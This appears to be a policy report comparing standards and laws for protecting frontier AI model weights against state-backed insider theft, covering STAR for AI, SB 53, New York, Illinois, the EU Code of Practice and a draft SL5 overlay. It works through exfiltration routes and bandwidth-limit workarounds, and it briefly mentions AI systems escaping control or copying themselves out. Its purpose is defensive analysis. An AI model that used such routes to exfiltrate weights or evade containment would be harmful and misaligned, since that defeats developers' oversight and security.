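STAR for AI (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) is the Alliance's scheme for checking companies against the Matrix. At Level 1, a company assesses itself with a 320-question questionnaire and submits the result to a public registry. At Level 2, it obtains a certification or attestation from an outside party (Cloud Security Alliance, *Downwind AI Escapes*, 2026).

STAR levels measure assurance, meaning how thoroughly someone has checked a company's claims, while RAND's levels show which attackers a company should be able to stop. Despite the similar names, a company at STAR Level 2 could be below, at or above RAND's SL2.

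An audit would make a difference in the test case. The developer might report in its self-assessment that only 60 employees can reach the weights, when an old permission still lets in all 200. An auditor who sampled the access records could find the mistake. But if the recruited employee is one of the 60 who need access, the auditor would confirm that the account is legitimate and would not flag it.

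Some invented figures show how assurance and protection interact. Suppose a developer's self-assessment is correct 70 percent of the time, and an audit raises that to 95 percent. Suppose also that ordinary controls would stop the recruit 10 percent of the time, and stronger ones, such as a copy-resistant interface and limits on outgoing data, would stop the recruit 60 percent of the time. If a false claim means no protection at all, the chance of stopping the theft is the chance that the claim is true multiplied by the chance that the controls stop the recruit.

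| | Self-assessment (70%) | Outside audit (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controls (10%) | 7% | 9.5% |
| Stronger controls (60%) | 42% | 57% |

The audit adds 2.5 percentage points with ordinary controls and 15 points with stronger controls (the second row). Stronger controls add 35 points without an audit. An audit therefore becomes more valuable as the requirements improve, but it cannot compensate for weak ones. RAND's levels have no checking scheme of their own, so a scheme like STAR would be useful if it had suitable requirements to check.

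Even a Level 2 audit might be too shallow for that purpose. Checking that a company has a policy and follows it takes different skills from judging whether an intelligence service could get around its hardware. A public registry is also of limited use here, because a detailed account of how a developer guards its weights would help an attacker plan.

### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

In June 2026, the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit linked to the Alliance, began work on an extension to the Matrix that would add stricter controls for advanced AI, with funding from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* describes an expert group that includes national security professionals and specialists in AI safety and cybersecurity. The group plans to write the controls, test them in pilot audits during 2027 and publish the annex that December.

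According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the project will identify the most relevant existing controls, add new ones where there are gaps, and define the evidence that an independent assessor needs. This method would suit weight security well. The pilot assessments should include AI labs. A group with national security experience could also specify which attackers a control must withstand.

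So far, however, the plan focuses on AI systems that escape human control. Its examples include containment, limits on autonomy, and tests of whether a kill switch works under pressure. It does not mention weight theft, but the expert group may add it, since the published plan gives only examples. Leaving it out of the final annex would be strange, because a developer's kill switch has no effect on a copy that a thief runs elsewhere.

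### The five questions

The Matrix identifies weights as an asset more explicitly than the ISO standards do, but only in its guidelines. An auditor should verify that the developer classifies its weights by confidentiality and commercial value and lists them in a secure registry. The underlying specification covers assets at all of the provider's sites, so the test-case developer could not leave out its second data centre. But the guidelines describe an inventory of models and their versions, which might not include every copy of the weights.

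The model-security domain comes closest to describing an attacker in MDS-06, where the auditor checks that the developer ranks attacks such as poisoning, prompt injection, extraction and evasion by feasibility, impact and likelihood. The developer doesn't have to assume that a state wants the weights. Several other controls, including those on background checks and access reviews, depend on how much risk the developer is willing to accept.

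A company selects the controls that apply to its role and systems. The matrix does not group controls into levels of protection, and a higher STAR level means a more independent check of the same controls.

The Matrix covers measures specific to weight theft better than ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 304 223 does. Its guidelines cover encryption of the weights, separate tracking of their keys, secure transport and alerts for suspicious transfers. But the four domains counted above do not require a copy-resistant interface or a hardware limit on outgoing data.

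The tests in the model-security domain simulate attacks on the model's behaviour, such as prompt injection. Auditors can also ask for penetration-test reports as evidence of secure software development. A penetration test could show whether the recruited employee could get the weights out, but only if the developer included its storage servers in the test and let the testers start with an employee's account.

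## Laws and company policies that require weight security, and the standards they point to

A voluntary standard matters more if a law or a company's published policy requires a developer to follow it. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that cover the security of frontier model weights. None of the three state laws names a standard. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names one document on weight security, RAND's report, and only as an example of relevant guidance.

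### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DWT (2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the law, however capable it is.

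These companies must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach ten subjects. In AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53* (2025), the first subject is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The seventh is preventing "internal or external parties" from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission.

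The seventh subject fits the test case better than most of the general standards do, because copying the file to a state's servers is a transfer and the recruited employee is an internal party. But the law does not distinguish between kinds of party, so a framework can describe defences against a careless contractor without mentioning an intelligence service.

The law doesn't define "unreleased." The word most naturally covers any weights the developer has not published. But the same law uses "release date" for the day a model becomes available, so a developer could argue that the duty ends when customers start using the model, even though the weights are still secret. Both readings cover a model on a research cluster before customers can use it.

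The law regulates how a company describes its security more than the security itself. A framework that listed only encryption and strong passwords would still describe the company's practices. The company must follow its framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It can be fined up to $1 million per violation of the framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. For the smallest company covered, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

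A theft might also stay secret, because developers have to report the exfiltration of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a state copied the weights and ran them quietly in a closed facility, the developer would not have to report the theft under that rule. Other developers would then lack evidence about how often such thefts happen, which they need for their risk assessments.

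### What New York and Illinois add

New York's legislature originally went further than California. The RAISE Act it passed in 2025 required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original article with disclosure duties on the same ten subjects as California's.

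The amended Act still differs from California's law in several ways, two of which could affect what a framework has to contain. First, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which gives the state a better argument against a one-sentence answer. Second, New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that California's agency has no such broad power, and that the New York department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The department could perhaps require developers to say which attackers they plan for. Whether it could prescribe the defences is less clear, because the Act requires developers to describe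 them.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, a summary for privacy professionals, gives the effective date as 1 January 2027 and describes a duty to adopt safeguards against theft. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires less at first. From that date, a large developer must have filed a disclosure statement with its addresses, owners and contacts. The duty to publish and follow a framework starts a year later and uses the same wording on weights as California's law.

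Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The auditor sees the unredacted framework and reports whether the company has substantially complied. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and take no notes, which is reasonable when the documents describe how it guards its weights.

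The audit makes specific promises much more valuable because the auditor can check them. For example, if a developer's framework promises a register of every copy of the weights, the auditor can ask to see it, whereas a promise of "appropriate" protection leaves little to check. The Act requires the auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but it does not require experience working with experts in espionage or hardware security.

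| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how it "handles" each subject | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Normal deadline for reporting a theft that causes death or injury | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
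| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These laws may not survive in their present form. DWT warned in April 2026 that the New York and California laws could be prime targets of President Trump's executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

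### Could an ISO certificate answer the question about standards?

Suppose the test-case developer writes in its framework that it holds ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and uses both standards to manage risk. Both are international standards, and none of the state laws specifies which standards count or how much of the company they must cover. This statement would probably adequately address the first subject in California and Illinois. New York might expect the developer to add the certificates' scope and the controls it selected.

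The certificates would not cover the seventh subject, because the developer must separately describe how it secures its weights. It could do so by listing controls it already has under ISO/IEC 27001, such as staff screening, access permissions and encryption. The framework would then cover both subjects, but the recruited employee could still copy the weights file.

A developer can create legal risk by overstating what a certificate covers. Its framework could be materially misleading if it implies that a certificate covering only products sold to customers also covers the research cluster. The laws excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but a cautious lawyer would still state the certificate's scope. Readers would then know what the certificate covers, which company websites often leave unclear.

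Requiring developers to comply with their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A developer can hardly break a promise of "appropriate access controls", but it would break a promise of two-person approval for every access to the weights the first time an engineer acted alone in an emergency. New York's "in detail" requirement counters this incentive only if the regulator enforces it.

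The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" could cover RAND's levels, even though RAND says they are not a standard. But RAND's experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, so a developer could argue that there is no consensus on the measures meant to stop attacks by states.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are meant to be the most capable ones. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

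The Code, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which is based on Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act, requires signatories to give their models and physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", so that the risks from theft and unauthorised access or release are acceptable. The commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers models already on sale. It is unclear whether the American wording covers them too. The Code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, since a thief would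 have little reason to steal them.

Measure 6.1 comes closer than anything in the general standards to requiring defences matched to specific attackers. The developer must define a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors its defences should stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The measure does not name state attackers, so the developer has to include them only if it expects them. But it must consider the current and expected capabilities of its models, which makes it harder to claim that no state would be interested in a very powerful one.

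The Code then lists security measures in an appendix. Several of them would directly affect the employee in the test case.

| Measure in the Code | Effect on the recruited employee |
|---|---|
| Internal registry of every device and location that stores weights | Would include both data centres and any forgotten research copy |
| Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Could expose a copy to a portable drive |
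| Encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a dedicated chip | Little, if the employee's account can decrypt the file |
| Confidential computing "as appropriate" | Could hide the weights from the employee while the model runs |
| Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output | Would slow down copying through the interface |
| Fewer people with access through unhardened interfaces | Might remove the employee's access |
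| Background checks on people with read or write access | Little, if the state recruited the employee after the check |
| Periodic integrity tests of staff | Might reveal that the employee is willing to break the rules |
| Frequent attack exercises "as appropriate" | Could show whether an insider can get the file out |

This list is far better for weight security than ISO/IEC 42001's 38 controls or EN 304 223's 72 provisions. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves developers room to argue about whether they must use confidential computing and attack exercises, two of the measures most useful against a state attacker. Developers are expected to get independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate.

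The Code's security requirements depend partly on the model's capabilities. Each developer normally defines its own risk tiers and describes the security it would need at each, and it can introduce measures in stages as its models improve. One company's top tier might therefore match RAND's SL3, while another's matches SL4.

Signatories "may be able to rely on international standards to the extent they cover" the chapter's provisions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would therefore help them very little with weight security, because the standard has almost no matching controls. The draft European standard prEN 18282 would not supply the missing controls either, because it is mainly for high-risk systems.

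The developer also has to explain in a report to the AI Office how its measures meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with relevant international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A Californian framework can leave out details to protect the company's cybersecurity, so the AI Office can notice a weak explanation much more easily than the Californian public can.

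### Developers' own frameworks

Under these laws, a developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework, so the wording of these frameworks matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on 65 criteria for risk management. The scores ran from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 percent. The study graded written commitments on risk in general, so a low score does not show that a company guards its weights badly.

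More relevantly, it found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing significant actions. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

A commitment can cite RAND and still be imprecise. Google DeepMind has described its recommended security as "generally aligned with" a RAND level. From that phrase, readers can tell which class of attacker the company has in mind, which they couldn't tell from "appropriate security," but not which measures it has adopted. If a level consisted of 40 measures, "generally aligned" would fairly describe a developer that had 36 of them. But if the missing four included the copy-resistant interface and the second person's approval, the recruited employee could still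 take the file.

Such wording is defensible because nobody certifies companies against RAND's levels, so the evidence can't support a claim to meet SL3 exactly. A developer could still list the measures it has not adopted, the systems its claim covers and who checked them. These details would also make a reference to ISO/IEC 27001 more useful.

A sample framework by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, requires security that meets at least RAND's SL3 goals, and stronger security for models that pose greater risks. The final EU Code has no such minimum. A company that met only METR's minimum would still be vulnerable to attacks by a state.

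### Two readings of open wording

California's open wording lets a developer adopt a better standard as soon as one exists, without waiting for the legislature. If the state had named a standard in 2025, the obvious candidates would have been general ones such as ISO/IEC 42001, and developers could have treated its requirements as the limit of their duty. The EU Code is similarly open, because "relevant international standards" can include ones that nobody has written yet. The people who led its drafting also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

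Open wording also lets a developer choose a weak standard and keep it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year from 2027, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies are covered, not to the level of security required. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures.

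At present the less favourable reading fits the state laws better. A developer that accurately cites a general standard and follows it is unlikely to be faulted by California's attorney general or an Illinois auditor, though New York's regulator might ask for more detail. A weak standard is harder to defend in the EU, where the developer has to show that its measures would stop the attackers it has named, although it chooses most of those attackers itself.

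A better standard could change this without new legislation. If it specified the attacker and the measures needed to stop that attacker, a developer could cite the standard in a Californian framework, an Illinois auditor could check each measure, and the AI Office could ask a company that had not adopted the standard to explain why.

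## A weight-security standard built on a general control catalogue

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard that specifies both the attacker and the measures to stop it. It targets SL5, the RAND security level for withstanding the most capable states. Most of the draft consists of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so it shows what a general catalogue can contribute to protecting weights and what it lacks.

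Members of the SL5 Task Force, a project of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, wrote the draft (version 0.1, March 2026). Government specialists, data-centre companies and security staff from frontier developers contributed. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though being listed does not imply endorsement. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

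### NIST SP 800-53 and its baselines

US federal agencies must implement a minimum set of controls from SP 800-53, and private companies can use it voluntarily. The catalogue has 20 families of controls, such as access control and personnel security. Each control has a code, such as SC-7, which covers the boundary between a system and the outside. SC-7(10) is an "enhancement" that adds a requirement to SC-7.

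Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. PS-3 requires an organisation to screen people before they get access and to rescreen them later, but the organisation decides when and how often to rescreen. This lets a tax office and a weapons laboratory use the same text, but a company could also write "every ten years" and have a complete control.

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) provides three baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls. An organisation separately rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high, and the highest rating determines its baseline. A frontier developer would presumably rate the confidentiality of its weights as high.

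Unlike the requirements of the general AI standards, these baselines rise in levels, but the levels depend on how much damage a breach would do, not on how strong the attacker is. As NIST acknowledges, the baselines therefore do not address insider threats or "advanced persistent threats" (skilled intruders, often working for a state, who stay in a network for a long time). An organisation that faces either will probably need more controls from the catalogue, and the developer in the test case faces both in the same person.

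NIST expects organisations to adjust a baseline to their own situation, which it calls tailoring. They can drop controls that don't apply, replace ones that cost too much with something comparable, add others and set any values the controls leave open, as long as they record their reasons. An overlay is a set of these adjustments made once for a group of similar systems. By NIST's definition it can be more or less strict than the original baseline, so an overlay doesn't necessarily provide strong security.

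### Why the authors chose an overlay

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for writing the standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. SP 800-53 is well tested, and high-security organisations usually choose it. Organisations that already use it can easily adopt an overlay. Readers can also see what is new, because each entry prints NIST's text word for word, followed by the SL5 additions.

The last reason is the most convincing, because readers can see exactly where the general text falls short and assessors can test the additions separately. Ease of adoption depends on how well a developer already knows the catalogue. A cloud company that sells to the US government will know it well, but ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certification does not require its use.

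The draft is also incomplete on its own because it is an overlay. The finished version will build on Impact Level 6, a set of US Defense Department requirements for cloud systems that hold classified information. A developer that implemented only version 0.1 would have shielded rooms and vetted staff but might lack ordinary controls that the authors assume are already in place.

### The attacker and the assets

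The draft adopts RAND's OC5 attacker, an operation with about 1,000 experts, years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion. An assessor can therefore judge a measure by whether it would hinder such an operation. Under EN 304 223, the assessor would instead have to argue about what is "proportionate".

The standard is mainly intended for developers close to fully automating AI research. The authors expect that a model at that stage will be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the answers the company could sell. The standard therefore has developers train and run protected models on an "SL5 Network" that is air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks. Few companies would accept this design today, because customers could not use a protected model over the internet.

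That network contains smaller "Weight Enclaves", which hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, such as those that train and run the model. Researchers and AI agents do most of their work in the wider network and send requests to an enclave. Each enclave must fit within one physical facility.

The protection applies to "covered models", which are those above a capability threshold that the developer sets. A developer that set the threshold too high could follow every control without covering its best model. Besides weights, the protected assets include the model's inputs and outputs, and research and software that would help a rival build a similar model.

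### From the general text to the SL5 text

The table shows how the draft changes six of the catalogue's controls.

| Control | General text | SL5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration, SC-7(10) | Prevent it, and test for it at an interval the organisation chooses | Hardware limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave |
| Authorised software, CM-7(5) | Run only software on an approved list | Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody can program there interactively |
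| Code authentication, SI-7(15) | Verify signatures on chosen software before installation | AI chips in an enclave verify all code before running it |
| Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | Require two people for chosen actions | Two people for operations on weights, at least one of them from the highest vetting tier |
| Screening, PS-3 | Screen staff before access, and again at a chosen interval | A detailed background form for everyone, and rescreening every 13 to 18 months |
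| Purchasing, SA-4 | Put security requirements in contracts | Security features built into AI chips, and shielded racks for systems that process covered models |

The software controls address an easy way to steal the weights, in which the recruited employee writes a short script that reads them and sends them somewhere else. Under the general text, a company could approve a programming tool that would run the script. The SL5 version prevents this by banning such tools from the enclave and requiring every program to be tested and signed.

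Signed programs can still leak data in combination. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of memory and another exports results. Each is harmless alone, but someone who controls the host computer could run them in an order that exports the weights. The draft suggests that the chip's firmware could enforce an approved sequence of operations, or that the developer could merge operations into larger units and verify that these don't leak data.

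Developers cannot buy the necessary hardware off the shelf. Thiergart and colleagues report that current systems lack a defence against such combinations. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the main processor, whereas the draft requires the AI chip to control it. Commercial chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they plan for. Developers have to negotiate new features before a chip's design is final, which is years before delivery.

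The personnel controls assign every job to one of five "sensitivity levels", based on its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. These levels are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5. Everyone completes a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and the top two levels add interviews with the person and their references. People at the lowest level are rescreened every 18 months and those at the highest every 13. This is a clear advance on the AI Controls Matrix, under which a company might never recheck someone after hiring. However, a state could still recruit a custodian the week after a check.

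Requiring two people reduces that danger. If each employee independently has a one percent chance of giving in, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least two of 20 do is about 1.7 percent, compared with 18 percent for at least one. But among 200 employees, the chance of at least two is still about 60 percent. The rule works well only if few people have access, and a state that chooses its targets carefully will do better than these figures suggest.

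Shielding protects against a spy who picks up the computers' radio signals without touching the machines. The draft requires racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. OWASP's AI Exchange also recommends shielding but doesn't specify how much. The draft's figure makes its requirement testable, although the draft leaves open whether the figure needs to be so high.

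### The bandwidth limit

The limit on outgoing data is the draft's most direct defence against weight theft. Monitoring can miss a thief, but a hardware limit slows the copying even if nobody notices it. Dividing the size of the file by the rate gives the minimum copying time for the test-case model:

| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
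| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

The draft does not specify these limits or any others. Each developer has to set a limit that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given its attacker and the size of its model. An appendix lists the thresholds as an open question.

The missing number matters because the stated attacker has years. At one megabit per second, copying would take 93 days, which would help only if someone noticed the theft in that time. To make the copying last five years, the developer would have to limit the rate to about 51 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem.

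A thief may also be able to shorten the job. If rounding the weights shrank the file to a quarter of its size without ruining the model, the 93 days would fall to 23. If the developer had an enclave in each of its two data centres and the thief had help in both, copying half of the smaller file from each would take less than 12 days. But a thief who used only a tenth of the permitted flow to avoid attention would need ten times as long.

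Tighter limits restrict the developer's own work. At 48 bits per word, a limit of 51 kilobits per second allows roughly 1,000 words a second, enough for about 20 AI agents writing 50 words a second each. A company automating its research would want far more agents. The draft proposes removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. If reasoning made up nine tenths of the text, the same limit would serve about 200 agents. Developers could also move data-heavy work into the enclave, or have the protected model send out brief plans for weaker models to carry out.

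The approach assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs the work requires. If it isn't, the authors say, the developer needs other controls. Larger models help, since a ten-terabyte model could have ten times the outflow of a one-terabyte model and still take as long to copy.

Even after getting past the limit, the recruit would have the file only on the wider SL5 Network. To get it out of the company, they would have to carry it out of a guarded building or defeat the air gap.

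The draft permits large transfers on encrypted physical media. A courier carrying one terabyte drive a day would move as much data as a connection running at about 93 megabits per second. Drives could therefore provide a way around the network limit unless the developer guards them and their keys well. Version 0.1 calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" but includes no controls from the catalogue's media-protection family. The planned mapping to Impact Level 6 may fill that gap.

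The testing requirement is also unfinished. The general text of SC-7(10) requires exfiltration tests at an interval that the organisation chooses. The SL5 version leaves the interval blank and does not specify who should do the testing or how skilled they should be. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked specifications for top-tier attack exercises second among the most cost-effective projects in the field. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such exercises, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

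### Rules from classified facilities

SP 800-53 had no direct equivalent to the building requirements the authors needed, so they turned to Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms where officials handle some of the most sensitive classified information.

The draft requires every computer with a network path to protected information to be in a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken, soundproof barrier, with shielding to keep radio signals in. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. Only people at the highest sensitivity level can enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

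The draft's rules on cables are stricter than the government's own. The government requires physically protected cables only for unencrypted traffic, while the draft requires them for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted.

These rules would hinder the recruited employee more than most of the controls in the general AI standards would. The employee could not bring in a phone or be alone with the servers, and would have to leave through a double-door entrance. The effect of these rules depends on how strictly the company enforces them.

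Enforcement is weaker in the draft than in the original system. The government decides whether the rooms in a classified facility meet the standard, but the draft leaves that decision to the company's own chief security officer or site manager. The draft questions whether self-certification offers meaningful assurance. An executive has an obvious reason to approve an imperfect room if rejecting it would delay a training run.

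### What version 0.1 leaves out

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design. It contains 43 controls and enhancements from ten of the catalogue's 20 families, and the missing families include incident response, audit logs and security assessment. Ten of the 43 mostly refer readers to NIST's separate guide to supply chain security. Starting with the slow measures makes sense, since a company can change its logging in weeks but cannot add a security feature to a chip that already exists.

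The larger omission is everything below SL5. For a company at about SL3, where the reported reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic, SL5 is far off, and the draft includes no intermediate stage at SL4. An overlay could include such stages, perhaps with a looser bandwidth limit and fewer facility rules, but this one does not yet have them.

The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. Many of the same defences would apply, but the draft leaves measures designed for that case to a later version. No such version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

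NIST has its own overlay project, described in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which lists model weights among the components to protect and plans a set of controls for AI developers. The title dates from October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The developer overlay would connect the catalogue's controls to NIST's existing guidance on secure development and misuse. So far the project has posted a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which does not centre on frontier developers. It has not published a class of attacker or a bandwidth limit for weights.

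### Open questions and the cost to research

Three uncertainties could change the architecture. The authors do not know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in the outside data a model learns from. They are also unsure whether a state could break into long-distance links between sites, even with two encryption devices from different makers in series.

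Vetting is crucial for the test case. A company can check public records and interview references, but it cannot see intelligence files on foreign recruiters. The draft suggests classified contracts, information sharing or new legislation to close this gap. Local law may also limit the company's own efforts, since the draft lists monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question. It also leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard.

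The draft extends some ordinary controls well beyond their usual meaning. For outside data, it applies NIST's rules on malicious code to poisoned training data and to prompts designed to make a model misbehave. All outside data must wait in a separate staging area for automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. But the draft acknowledges that the best available methods do not work against sophisticated attackers. A company could therefore fully comply with this control and still let a well-made attack through.

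The restriction on links between enclaves could be the most burdensome. Enclaves must not have a direct network connection to each other, and large transfers between them must travel on physical media. Training one model across the test-case developer's two data centres would mean exchanging enormous amounts of data during training. The paper acknowledges that such training may be infeasible under its rules, and offers a speculative alternative that synchronises the sites once a day by moving drives.

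Researchers would also lose the freedom to try out code directly on the weights. People and AI agents could still run unreviewed experiments in confined environments on the wider network, but studying a model's internals requires access to the weights, so that work must be done in the enclave with tested and signed code. The draft does not estimate the financial cost or the research time lost.

Companies may be unwilling to adopt such rules while their competitors do not, so the Task Force proposes that they prepare the slow parts now and accept the restrictions only once the threat justifies them. The forum post *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO* gives small examples, such as laying extra network cables early or monitoring which websites staff need before cutting off access. These preparations cost little, but shielded buildings and custom chip features are expensive, and a company would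 have to pay for them even if it never switched to SL5.

Public money could cover some of that, though a company that received it would still have to accept slower work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. It would protect AI systems from most attackers and make SL5 available if the country needed it. *AI Security Priorities* likewise favours public investment in security that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

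Timing may be a bigger problem than cost. The draft is mainly intended for a developer about to automate AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies on their current course will likely automate research before they reach SL5. The period when the protection matters most could then begin before the buildings and chips are ready.

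### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest is a smaller project for weights that leave the developer's buildings. Some customers want to run a frontier model on their own servers, for instance to keep data within their country. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the manifest as an open format in September 2026, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

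The developer sends the weights encrypted, with a signed policy that lists the software allowed to run them. To get the decryption key, the customer's server must answer a one-time challenge from a separate key service. It replies with evidence, signed by its hardware, of what it is and which software it is running. The key service checks this evidence against the policy and, if it matches, encrypts the key so that only that server can read it. The server must renew its permission regularly, and stop and erase the key if the permission lapses.

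This would help against a recruit who copied the encrypted file to an unapproved machine, because the key service would not send the key. It would not help if the recruit could add an export function to the approved software before the developer signed the policy. Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, similarly writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that approving an application does not remove its ability to export weights.

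The public demonstration passed 91 tests, but these show only that the software follows its own rules. Siddique describes them as a self-test, not independent certification. The demonstration runs as ordinary software with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and it skips the cryptographic check of the graphics chip, where most of a model's computation takes place. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100 chip.

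Even on real hardware, a valid signature does not prove that the signer is genuine. According to Pogorelec, an attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can produce signatures that look the same as the chip's own. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and when the machine is in a customer's data centre, the customer, or a state that controls the site, has plenty of time alone with it.

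## Older standards that grade security by attacker

Some older standards define security levels by the kind of attacker each level should withstand. IEC 62443 does this for industrial control systems, and Common Criteria does it for products such as smartcards. EN 303 645, the standard for household devices, has no such levels, but it began as a voluntary British code and later gained legal force. The UK's AI code may follow the same path.

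### IEC 62443 and industrial control systems

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the computers that run power grids, chemical plants and other industrial processes. The International Society of Automation and the IEC develop it together. According to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from the industry alliance ISAGCA, the drafting committee first considered ordinary IT standards but found them insufficient because an attack on a plant can kill people or damage the environment.

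The committee still built on general catalogues. ISO/IEC 27002 and NIST SP 800-53 were key inputs to the part of the series that contains the levels, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013). This is good evidence that general security controls can become a graded standard. Each level describes the attacker a system should withstand:

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
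| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

The plant's owner divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and assesses the risk to each zone to set its target level. Suppliers state a capability level, which is the level their product can provide when properly configured. Once the system is running, the owner measures the achieved level.

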